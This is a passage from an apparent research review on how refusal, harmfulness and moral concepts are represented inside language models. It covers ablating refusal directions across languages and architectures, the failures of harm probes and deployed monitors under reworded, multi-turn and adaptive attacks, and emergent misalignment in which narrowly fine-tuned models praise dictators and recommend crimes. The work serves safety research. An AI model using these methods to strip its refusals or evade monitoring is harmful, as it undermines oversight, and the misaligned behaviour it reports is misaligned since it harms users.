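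Khindkar and Povarova compared how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Ablating the features tied to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of the questions at 100%. Ablating the features tied to the questions cut refusals of the questions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. A single shared direction would not produce this pattern, though the experiment used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and after the second ablation the model mostly became evasive instead of answering.

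They also argue that the usual refusal direction is a mixture, because its cosine similarity with their harmful-request direction is only 0.68, but this doesn't follow because they computed the two directions by different methods. Even with the same prompts, the difference in methods alone could produce a similarity that low when there are ten prompts per category and 3,584 numbers per activation.

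Some directions affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction to questions about the model, it still refused, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, took directions for 11 categories of risk, removed the component they shared, and steered three models with the remainders. Some remainders still carried harmfulness and others did not, and the pattern was similar across models. The remainders were perpendicular to the shared harm direction at every layer, but adding them moved later activations towards it. So harmfulness has a common component and some specific ones, which again interact.

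### Which counts describe the model

Some of these numbers don't measure anything about the model. A difference of means always gives one direction, and the number of datasets or categories limits the dimension of any subspace built from them. The number of harm features depends on the dictionary size and the cut-off for including a feature.

Measured counts, such as a participation ratio or the dimension of a refusal cone, depend on the layer, token position, prompts and threshold as well as the model, so they are most useful for comparing models or training methods with everything else held fixed. In such comparisons, larger Qwen2.5 models supported refusal cones of higher dimension, and Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions for different risks were further apart in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in Llama 2. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) measured stable ranks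 of about 1 to 3 for refusal, and reports that training on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank and weaken ablation attacks.

Studies using several methods found that refusal has more than one dimension in the models tested, because interventions can damage one kind of refusal and leave another intact. They also found that one direction has a much larger effect than the rest, which explains why editing a single direction can work so well without removing everything that contributes to refusal. Harmfulness seems to have a similar structure, though there is less evidence for it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found that probes for many kinds of harm span a low-dimensional subspace, and that steering along its main direction nearly eliminated harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks. No one has yet run comparable tests of whether the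 directions in the moral subspace are independent, so its number of dimensions still reflects how researchers constructed it.

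## How harm and moral probes fare on unfamiliar, hostile and disputed cases

Most of the tests so far drew their training and test examples from the same source, so a probe could rely on that source's typical topics and wording. A probe that detects harmfulness itself should also work on requests from other sources, including those written to mislead it. Cases on which people disagree raise a different problem because the correct answer is unclear.

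### Unfamiliar datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained to detect malicious requests on seven post-trained models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from seven public safety benchmarks and harmless ones from four collections of ordinary instructions and questions. The probes read the last token's activation at the last layer. They were about 99% accurate when the training and test requests came from the same datasets.

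They then trained probes on one harmful dataset and one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and tested them on three other datasets. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

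Changing the cut-off would not fix the worst of these probes. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged none of the HarmBench requests but 10% of the harmless Dolly ones, so a cut-off low enough to catch some harmful requests would flag even more harmless ones. One likely reason for the failure is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas requests in Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would classify nearly all the training examples correctly but then label most harmful commands harmless.

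Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still classified 63 to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. The probes also reacted to individual words. They wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. Most of the moral features that Liga and colleagues examined reacted similarly to the word "morally".

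In a further experiment, GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, and the probes then classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues say this confirms that the probes had relied on the format of the instructions. But the same kind of probe classified most harmful requests from unseen datasets as harmless, so it may classify almost any unfamiliar text that way. Rewording the harmful originals as well would help show which explanation is right.

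Probing a different layer didn't solve the problem. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, no probe on the first, middle or last layer of three models scored above 46% on AdvBench. Results were similar for base and post-trained models.

### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

Probes can also flag legitimate requests as harmful. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 pairs of requests that share a topic and similar wording, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation use much the same vocabulary. For each of five models, he computed a difference of means between 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, then set the cut-off to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

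The probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 on new AdvBench requests and the harmless XSTest requests, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. With the cut-off unchanged, the probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate requests paired with them.

The probes still partly distinguished harmful requests from legitimate ones, scoring the harmful request above its partner in 83 to 93% of pairs. Suppose the harmful requests in three pairs score 3, 6 and 9, and their partners score 2, 5 and 8. The probe orders every pair correctly, but any cut-off low enough to catch all three harmful requests also blocks at least two legitimate ones, because the topic affects the score more than the harm does. Even when Schwarz chose new cut-offs using other matched pairs, the two error rates averaged 23 to 33%.

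Schwarz's probes rarely flagged the requests in XSTest, unlike those of Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different layers and different ways of combining tokens, so sensitivity to trigger words depends partly on how researchers build the probe. A low error rate on XSTest evidently doesn't guarantee a low one on matched pairs.

### Training on more sources

Both studies trained each probe on a single source of harmful requests. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 benchmarks and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. With ordinary prompts, the AUROC on one measure of transfer to an unseen source was 0.93 in Llama-3.1 8B, 0.96 in Qwen3.5 9B and 0.74 in Gemma-4 12B. AUROC measures ranking, so these figures are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' accuracies at a fixed cut-off, but they suggest that much of the collapse came from narrow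 training data.

After each request, David and Fomin also added an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the model's activation at the end of that instruction. Gemma's transfer score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. In the main comparison, the average gain was 3.8 percentage points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen, which had little room to improve.

The instruction worked nearly as well when it used the meaningless classes "A" and "B", with gains of 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. An unrelated fact about the ocean had no effect in Llama and a smaller effect in Gemma. The request to classify therefore matters more than the mention of malice, at least for ranking. David and Fomin claim only that the instruction makes the activations easier to read across datasets, not that the probe detects harmfulness.

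### Probes in deployed systems

Google and Anthropic use probes to monitor their models because probes reuse activations the model has already computed and so add almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

Their training data combined ordinary user traffic with attack requests and harmless security questions, both curated by cybersecurity experts. It also included synthetic conversations, some of which became malicious after several turns. The researchers left very long prompts and known jailbreaks out of training, then tested the probes on both. The table compares two probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model prompted to classify each request.

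| Error | Linear probe, average over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
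| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, an attack of 90 tokens makes up only one ten-thousandth of the tokens averaged. The selected probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. This solved most of the problem without training on long prompts. A related probe without the windows missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts. Including long prompts in its training data reduced that to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

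In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built a monitor for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 using synthetic conversations, which a fine-tuned copy of the same model had scored for harm. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, none of whom had contributed to the training data. With the cut-off set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

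Anthropic's production system uses such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a first filter. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. The whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those the probe sent on. The low rate of false alarms therefore depends on the whole system, and the probe alone would flag far more exchanges at that cut-off. In roughly 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no single method that worked on all eight target questions.

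These results show that probes can be useful on traffic they were not trained on, but they give less support to a single general harm direction. Each company defined harm narrowly and collected data for that definition. Google's selected probe isn't linear. Anthropic's probe reads every layer, and it did worse when Cunningham and colleagues restricted it to fewer layers. Each company also gets better results by combining its probe with a language model that reads the text.

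### Attacks spread over several turns

An attacker can split a harmful request across several messages that each look innocent. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied the harmfulness and refusal signals in such conversations. They tested three automated attack methods on Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with up to ten turns per conversation.

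The harmfulness directions came from activations at the last token of the user's message, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matched topics. The refusal-related directions were a proxy, computed from the difference in activations between successful and failed attacks at the token that ends the user's turn. On new goals, harmful conversations became easier to separate from harmless ones as the attack went on, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The harmfulness directions separated conversations better and more consistently than the refusal-related ones, and the two kinds of direction had low cosine similarity.

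Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by preventing the model from detecting harm. This fits the earlier finding that models can represent a request as harmful and still comply, but the evidence is only correlational. They acknowledge that later messages may also simply be more explicit. The comparison with refusal is uneven too, because successful and failed attacks can have the same harmful goal, whereas the harmless conversations include questions such as why Napoleon invaded Russia.

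An earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), which Husieva and Alvarez describe, seems to show the opposite. In Llama-3 8B, the model's representation of its own answer moved towards the harmless region as an attack progressed. That study used only five attacks and took its readings from the model's answers rather than the user's messages. It also defined the harmless region in a space derived from single messages. Both results are possible if a probe trained on single requests partly misses the harm signal that a long conversation produces.

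That signal is still hard to use for monitoring. In Husieva and Alvarez's experiments, the separation was weakest in the early turns, when stopping an attack would be most useful. Removing the conversation history generally weakened it too. Directions from one attack method worked less well on another, particularly when one of the two was X-Teaming, which plans its strategy in advance.

Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Training a model against a probe is also risky, because the model may learn to score well on the probe without becoming safer.

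### Cases on which people disagree

Studies of moral directions mostly exclude disputed cases. Liga and colleagues, for example, dropped the pairs of phrases their annotators disagreed on. This makes sense for finding a direction, but it leaves open how the direction behaves on disputed cases.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 acts. People largely agree about 80 of them and are almost evenly split on the other 20. Each act gets the majority's label, and a probe trained on such labels gives these invented results:

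| Number of acts | People who call each act wrong | Majority label | Probe matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | Wrong | 39 |
| 40 | 5% | Acceptable | 39 |
| 10 | 55% | Wrong | 5 |
| 10 | 45% | Acceptable | 5 |

The probe is 88% accurate overall, with 97.5% accuracy on the clear cases and 50%, no better than chance, on the disputed ones. The clear cases mostly determine the probe's decision boundary, and the disputed acts probably fall near it, where a small error changes the answer.

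The labels for disputed acts are unreliable as well. If five randomly chosen people vote on an act that 95% of the population calls wrong, the majority of the five will call it wrong 99.9% of the time. For an act that 55% call wrong, this falls to 59%, so a probe that always matched the population's majority view would still disagree with about four in ten labels for such acts. A probe trained on majority labels also has the same target for an act that 55% of people condemn as for one that 95% condemn.

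Real annotators disagree at least this much about dilemmas. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 dilemmas, and their agreement on the right decision was 0.32 to 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on which option was best for the person described was 0.92. A probe for what is best for the person can therefore learn from much more consistent labels than a probe for what is right.

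Few studies have tested probes directly on disputed cases. Reblitz-Richardson's 15 dilemma probes had an average accuracy of 94.2%, but they distinguished dilemmas from neutral text and did not identify which side was right. The nearest evidence comes from hate speech classifiers. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that their accuracy was more than 22 percentage points lower on posts where annotators had disagreed. Giving the classifier a separate output for each annotator widened the gap to 28 points.

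*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates disagreement over cases that are hard to judge from disagreement between people who consistently apply different standards. More votes can help with a hard case, but not when one person regards "You're being ridiculous" as offensive and another never does. If 90% of people in one country condemn an act and 20% in another do, the average is 55%, which describes neither country.

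People often disagree on such questions, both between and within countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) used survey data from 55 countries, in which some moral topics draw similar answers everywhere and others vary widely. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined a dataset of opinion questions from many countries and found that no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the combinations of question and country. Models prompted directly still tended to concentrate on one answer. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) found that a direction in BERT correlated with people's moral ratings, but cautioned that the ratings depended on the participants' culture and background.

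Datasets can also differ in what they label harmful. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes monitors that flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, although the test set's annotators considered it harmless. The monitors were following the standard of their training set, so some apparent failures to generalise are disagreements between two groups of annotators about what to allow.

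Models can also agree with people on a label for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) compared people's and models' judgments on 500 moral cases. The models often chose the majority's label but weighed considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping differently from people. A probe that matches people's labels may likewise track a consideration that usually accompanies their reasons rather than the reasons themselves, and the two are most likely to occur separately in disputed cases.

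### A missing concept or the wrong direction

When a probe fails on unfamiliar requests, the model may lack a general concept of harm, or the probe may have found a direction for something else. To find out which, Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether requests were safe. The models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench, where the probes had done badly. In Schwarz's study, probes trained on labels from the matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models he tested this way.

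Both results suggest that the probes learned the wrong direction. If the two training sets differ more in format than in harmfulness, the direction will mostly represent format. Training on more varied harmful requests, and on harmless requests about the same topics, should improve the direction.

However, Wang and colleagues did not report how the models answered on two harder tests, XSTest and the versions with harmless words. Asking a direct question also changes what the model computes. The model may work out whether a request is harmful only when prompted to, so the activations that an ordinary probe reads might not contain that information. David and Fomin's results for Gemma are compatible with this, as is the earlier finding that a utility probe lost accuracy when researchers removed the question about utility.

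Disputed cases may have no single right direction for a probe to find. A model could represent that 90% of people in one country and 20% in another condemn an act, but a probe trained on yes-or-no labels would not reveal that difference. Researchers could instead train probes to predict the share of people in each country who condemn an act, then test them on topics and countries absent from training. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) separates scenarios with a clearly preferable action from ambiguous ones, so its scenarios could show whether a probe's score moves towards the middle when the answer is unclear.

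## Whether the same directions appear across languages, model families and sizes

Most of the experiments so far used English text and computed a new direction for each model. Saying that the same direction exists in another language or model could mean three things:

- *Replication*: the same method also finds a direction there.
- *Shared geometry*: the two directions point the same way once researchers have lined up the two sets of activations.
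- *Transfer*: a direction found in one language or model still works in the other.

Replication means little by itself, because linear probes can read most concepts from most models.

### Refusal directions in different languages

A model processes all its languages in the same activation space, so researchers can compare directions across languages without first aligning separate spaces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. In models from four families, ablating the refusal direction computed from English made the models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect in three models, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages. The refusal directions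 from different languages were also roughly parallel.

Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

Yoruba was also the only language in the set with clearly scarce digital resources. Ivanova (2026) therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with after each language's direction was ablated.

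| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik to begin with, which leaves little room for compliance to rise. Ivanova corrects for this by computing

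share of the gap closed = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

In Bashkir, the English direction closes 81% of the gap, the Tajik direction 6%, and the Bashkir direction none. Neither the Tajik nor the Bashkir direction closes any of the gap in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that these two directions don't reliably control refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, which closes 63% of the gap in Belarusian.

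The weak results may also come from how the study computed these directions. The method keeps only harmful requests that the model leans towards refusing, and there are probably few of those in Bashkir or Tajik. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the readings, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction was closest to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was closest around layers 20 to 25. The translations were machine-generated, and Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

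### Whether models recognise harm in low-resource languages

Wang and colleagues attribute failures to refuse in other languages to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares an activation's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. But in Llama-3.1 8B, the two groups were better separated in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

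A silhouette score can also be low when harmful and harmless activations are easy to separate. Suppose they differ by four standard deviations along one direction, and 100 other directions contain only noise with the same standard deviation. A probe on the first direction would have an AUROC of 0.998, but the silhouette score would be only about 0.04, because most of the distance between activations would come from noise. Ivanova's score of 0.046 for Bashkir is therefore poor evidence that the model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

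Aziz, Hanif and Koto measured separation along a single direction in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The low-resource group contains Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, each with a share below 0.1%. Refusal of harmful requests fell sharply in that group.

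| Model | High-resource languages | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction v from the ten high-resource languages and scored each request by h · v. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. Information about harmfulness was therefore present in many cases where the model didn't refuse.

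The title overstates the result. Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so the signal was weaker as well as less effective. Ablating this direction also suppresses refusal, so it may partly be a refusal direction in Zhao and colleagues' sense. A low score could then mean that the model is less likely to refuse, not that it represents the request as less harmful.

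Aziz and colleagues also tried to repair the failures by using a small classifier to decide whether to add or remove the direction. They calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. The models then refused 67.2% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, up from 43.9%, and 12.7% of harmless ones, up from about 10%. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests the classifier missed. In Qwen, 68% were requests the model answered even with the direction added.

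GPT-4o-mini was used to classify responses as refusals or non-refusals. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 responses in the low-resource languages. In 32 of the 45 mismatches, GPT-4o-mini labelled a response as a refusal and the human labelled it as a non-refusal, so actual refusal rates in these languages are probably somewhat lower than reported. The AUROCs don't depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels, but they do depend on machine translations, which may not be equally harmful or natural in every language.

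### The same method in different families

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested replication on 12 models with about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, made up of the base, post-trained and abliterated versions of one model from each of four families. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests had an AUROC between 0.970 and 0.991 in every model. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless requests, it flagged 80% of harmful ones on average.

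Every harmful request from AdvBench ended in a full stop and almost no harmless request from Alpaca did, so a classifier that checked only for the full stop had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore had to remove the final punctuation first. Aziz and colleagues also took requests from these two datasets, so formatting may account for some of the separation they found between harmful and harmless requests, though it is unlikely to explain the effect of their direction on refusal.

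The geometry varied more than the accuracy. Between the base and post-trained versions, the harm direction turned by 17 to 39 degrees in three families, about as much as OLMo-3's moral subspace (40 degrees) or less. In Gemma-3, the harm direction turned by 73 degrees. At a 1% false alarm rate, the Gemma-3 base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the post-trained model, while the post-trained model's own direction caught 75.1%.

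Researchers can compare two models' directions only if they read the activations of both in the same way, because the reading method can matter as much as the choice of model. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from each activation entry's largest value across the request's tokens and another from the last token of the chat template. Within a single model, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average.

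The relation between harm and refusal also varies by model family. Among the five families that Chua and colleagues compared, Llama and Gemma separated harm from refusal most clearly in the prompts, while Mistral and Qwen mixed them more.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

Different models' activations don't share axes and may have different numbers of entries, such as 896 in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1,024 in Qwen3.5 0.8B. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) note in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that copying a direction unchanged from one model to another doesn't work even when the number of entries is the same.

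Researchers instead run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map from the source model's activations to the target's:

h_target ≈ W h_source + b

The matrix W has one row for each entry of the target's activation and one column for each entry of the source's, so the two models' activations can differ in width. Multiplying the source direction by W and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a direction in the target model.

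A map this flexible can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose it fits a set of harmful and harmless requests exactly. Averaging the equation over each group and subtracting gives

W d_source = d_target

so the source's difference of means lands exactly on the target's. This would happen even if the source's activations were random numbers. Between the two Qwen models above, W and b can fit up to 897 texts exactly, provided the source's activations are in general position. Penalising large weights, which is common practice, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

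*PRISM* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting the map between a smaller model and its larger sibling on harmless text only. Bosco and Srinivasan instead restrict the map to a rotation R, which preserves lengths and angles. They choose the R that minimises the sum of ‖h_target − R h_source‖² over the paired texts, which is called orthogonal Procrustes.

The researchers' main test transfers a harm probe from Llama-3.1 8B, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention over earlier tokens. In Falcon-Mamba, the rotated Llama probe and the model's own probe both had an AUROC of 1.00. On the hardest category of harm, which the researchers had held out, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and the native one 0.78. A rotation fitted on mismatched prompts gave 0.33.

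They then rotated Llama's refusal direction into three models with other architectures and removed it from each. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

| Target model | Unchanged | Rotated direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, in its Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
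| Zamba2, in its attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction gave 41.5%, so the rotated direction worked about as well. In RWKV-6, random directions also had a large effect, so that result is less specific to refusal.

Transfer of one refusal direction between models is weaker evidence of shared geometry than Bosco and Srinivasan suggest. They argue that a rotation can't create a refusal direction in the target model, so the two models must share one. But a rotation can map any single direction onto any other, and they fitted theirs on harmful and harmless requests, whose difference is prominent in both models. The test on held-out categories is better evidence, because passing it also required the rotation to line up kinds of harm that it wasn't fitted on.

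The similarity between two directions is also a poor guide to how well one will work in place of the other. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used rotations to transfer refusal directions between twelve identically trained models. Some transferred directions removed refusal about as fully as the target model's own direction, despite a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the target's candidate directions. Others had a similarity above 0.9 but only 59 to 79% of the own direction's effect.

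Transfer can still be useful when labels are scarce. At a 5% false alarm rate, a direction transferred from Llama to Falcon-Mamba caught 74.2% of harmful requests from an unseen category, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed in Falcon-Mamba from the same few labels.

### The convergence hypothesis

According to the representational convergence hypothesis, different networks represent the world more similarly as they improve, because they are all modelling the same world. The rotation results fit this hypothesis, but it also predicts that directions should match more closely between two strong models than between two weak ones. Bosco and Srinivasan's transfer experiments can't test that prediction because the models all had about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

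### Size

The smallest and largest models of known size in the studies described so far are:

| Direction | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | BERT (at most 0.34 billion parameters) | Llama-3.1 70B |
| Harm | Mamba 130M | Qwen2.5 72B |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 72B |

For harm, separability mostly stays the same as models get larger. In Llorente-Saguer's tests of Qwen3.5, the AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 0.99 from 2 to 9 billion parameters and was about the same at 0.8 billion, though scores this close to the maximum couldn't have risen much. Bosco and Srinivasan report 0.89 to 0.99 across five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. For preferences, however, Mazeika and colleagues' utility probes predicted choices better in larger models.

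Dimension shows no general trend with model size. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported refusal cones of higher dimension, but Reblitz-Richardson found that the effective dimension of activations just before the reply was slightly lower in GPT-OSS 20B than in OLMo-3 7B.

Causal effects persist in large models. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues steered moral ratings in models of 7 to 70 billion. It is harder to say whether the effects grow or shrink with model size, because steering strengths and normal refusal rates differ between models.

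The evidence is more mixed for models above 72 billion parameters. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe was more accurate in Qwen3.5 122B than in Gemma-3 27B, but their steering methods had no comparable effect in the larger model. The models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. Google and Anthropic use harm probes on Gemini and Claude models, but they don't publish the models' sizes, and those results concern detection, not steering.

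### Shared data and copied answers

Different models could have similar harm and refusal directions because their training data overlap, even if capable models don't have to represent these concepts the same way. Developers train on much of the same public web text, so their models learn the same associations. Some also post-train on answers written by other companies' models. A new model may then learn to decline the same requests as an older one, in the same wording, and two families trained on the same model's answers could end up with matching refusal directions.

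Copying can't explain all of the agreement, because BERT was released in 2018, before chat models' answers were common on the web, and it has a direction that correlates with people's moral ratings. Copying is a more plausible explanation for refusal, much of which comes from post-training. Shared training can also produce much of the agreement, since the rotated refusal direction fell short of the study's standard in only one of the twelve identically trained models.

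Researchers could test whether shared training data explains why harm directions match across models. They would train two models on text with no documents in common and no machine-written answers, then use harmless text to fit a rotation between their internal representations. If a harm direction carried over as well as it does between two models trained on the same text, shared data would not be the reason for the match.

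## The shared direction behind broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Steering a small chat model along a persona direction can stop most of its refusals. Training can also change a model's character, even when the examples are about something else. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

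The broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training suggests that the model already had a compact internal mechanism for producing it. Several groups have looked for such a mechanism in the activations. They disagree about whether there is one or several, and it is unclear whether it changes the model's morality or only the character the model plays.

### The original experiment

The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security hole, such as overly loose file permissions. None of the answers mentioned the hole or stated a harmful intent. Betley and colleagues then asked the trained model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

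The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives rates of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B.

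One control kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Training on this version produced much less broad misalignment, which suggests that the model responded to what the code implied about its author. However, Nadaf trained Qwen2.5 14B on both versions and found slightly more misaligned answers after the educational version (4.5 to 8.0%) than after the plain version (1.8 to 5.2%). The educational framing may therefore not reduce misalignment in every model, though rates this low are difficult to compare.

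### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect doesn't require training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. Training on incorrect answers had the same effect on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the misalignment isn't just a loss of safety training.

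The researchers then trained an SAE on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared the model before and after the bad training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misbehaviour, and computed how much the average activation of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features had changed.
2. They took 1,000 of the features that had risen most and steered the original model along each one.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

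The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona, so the researchers named it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. The change in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the behavioural test did not yet detect any misalignment.

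The toxic persona feature is the strongest of the features that control the misbehaviour. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature makes the model recommend more illegal acts but does not make it less accurate, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features produces factual errors.

### Reversing the effect

Wang and colleagues largely reversed the broad misbehaviour by briefly training the model that had learned from insecure code on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another field seem to suppress the broad misbehaviour more than the narrow misbehaviour that caused it.

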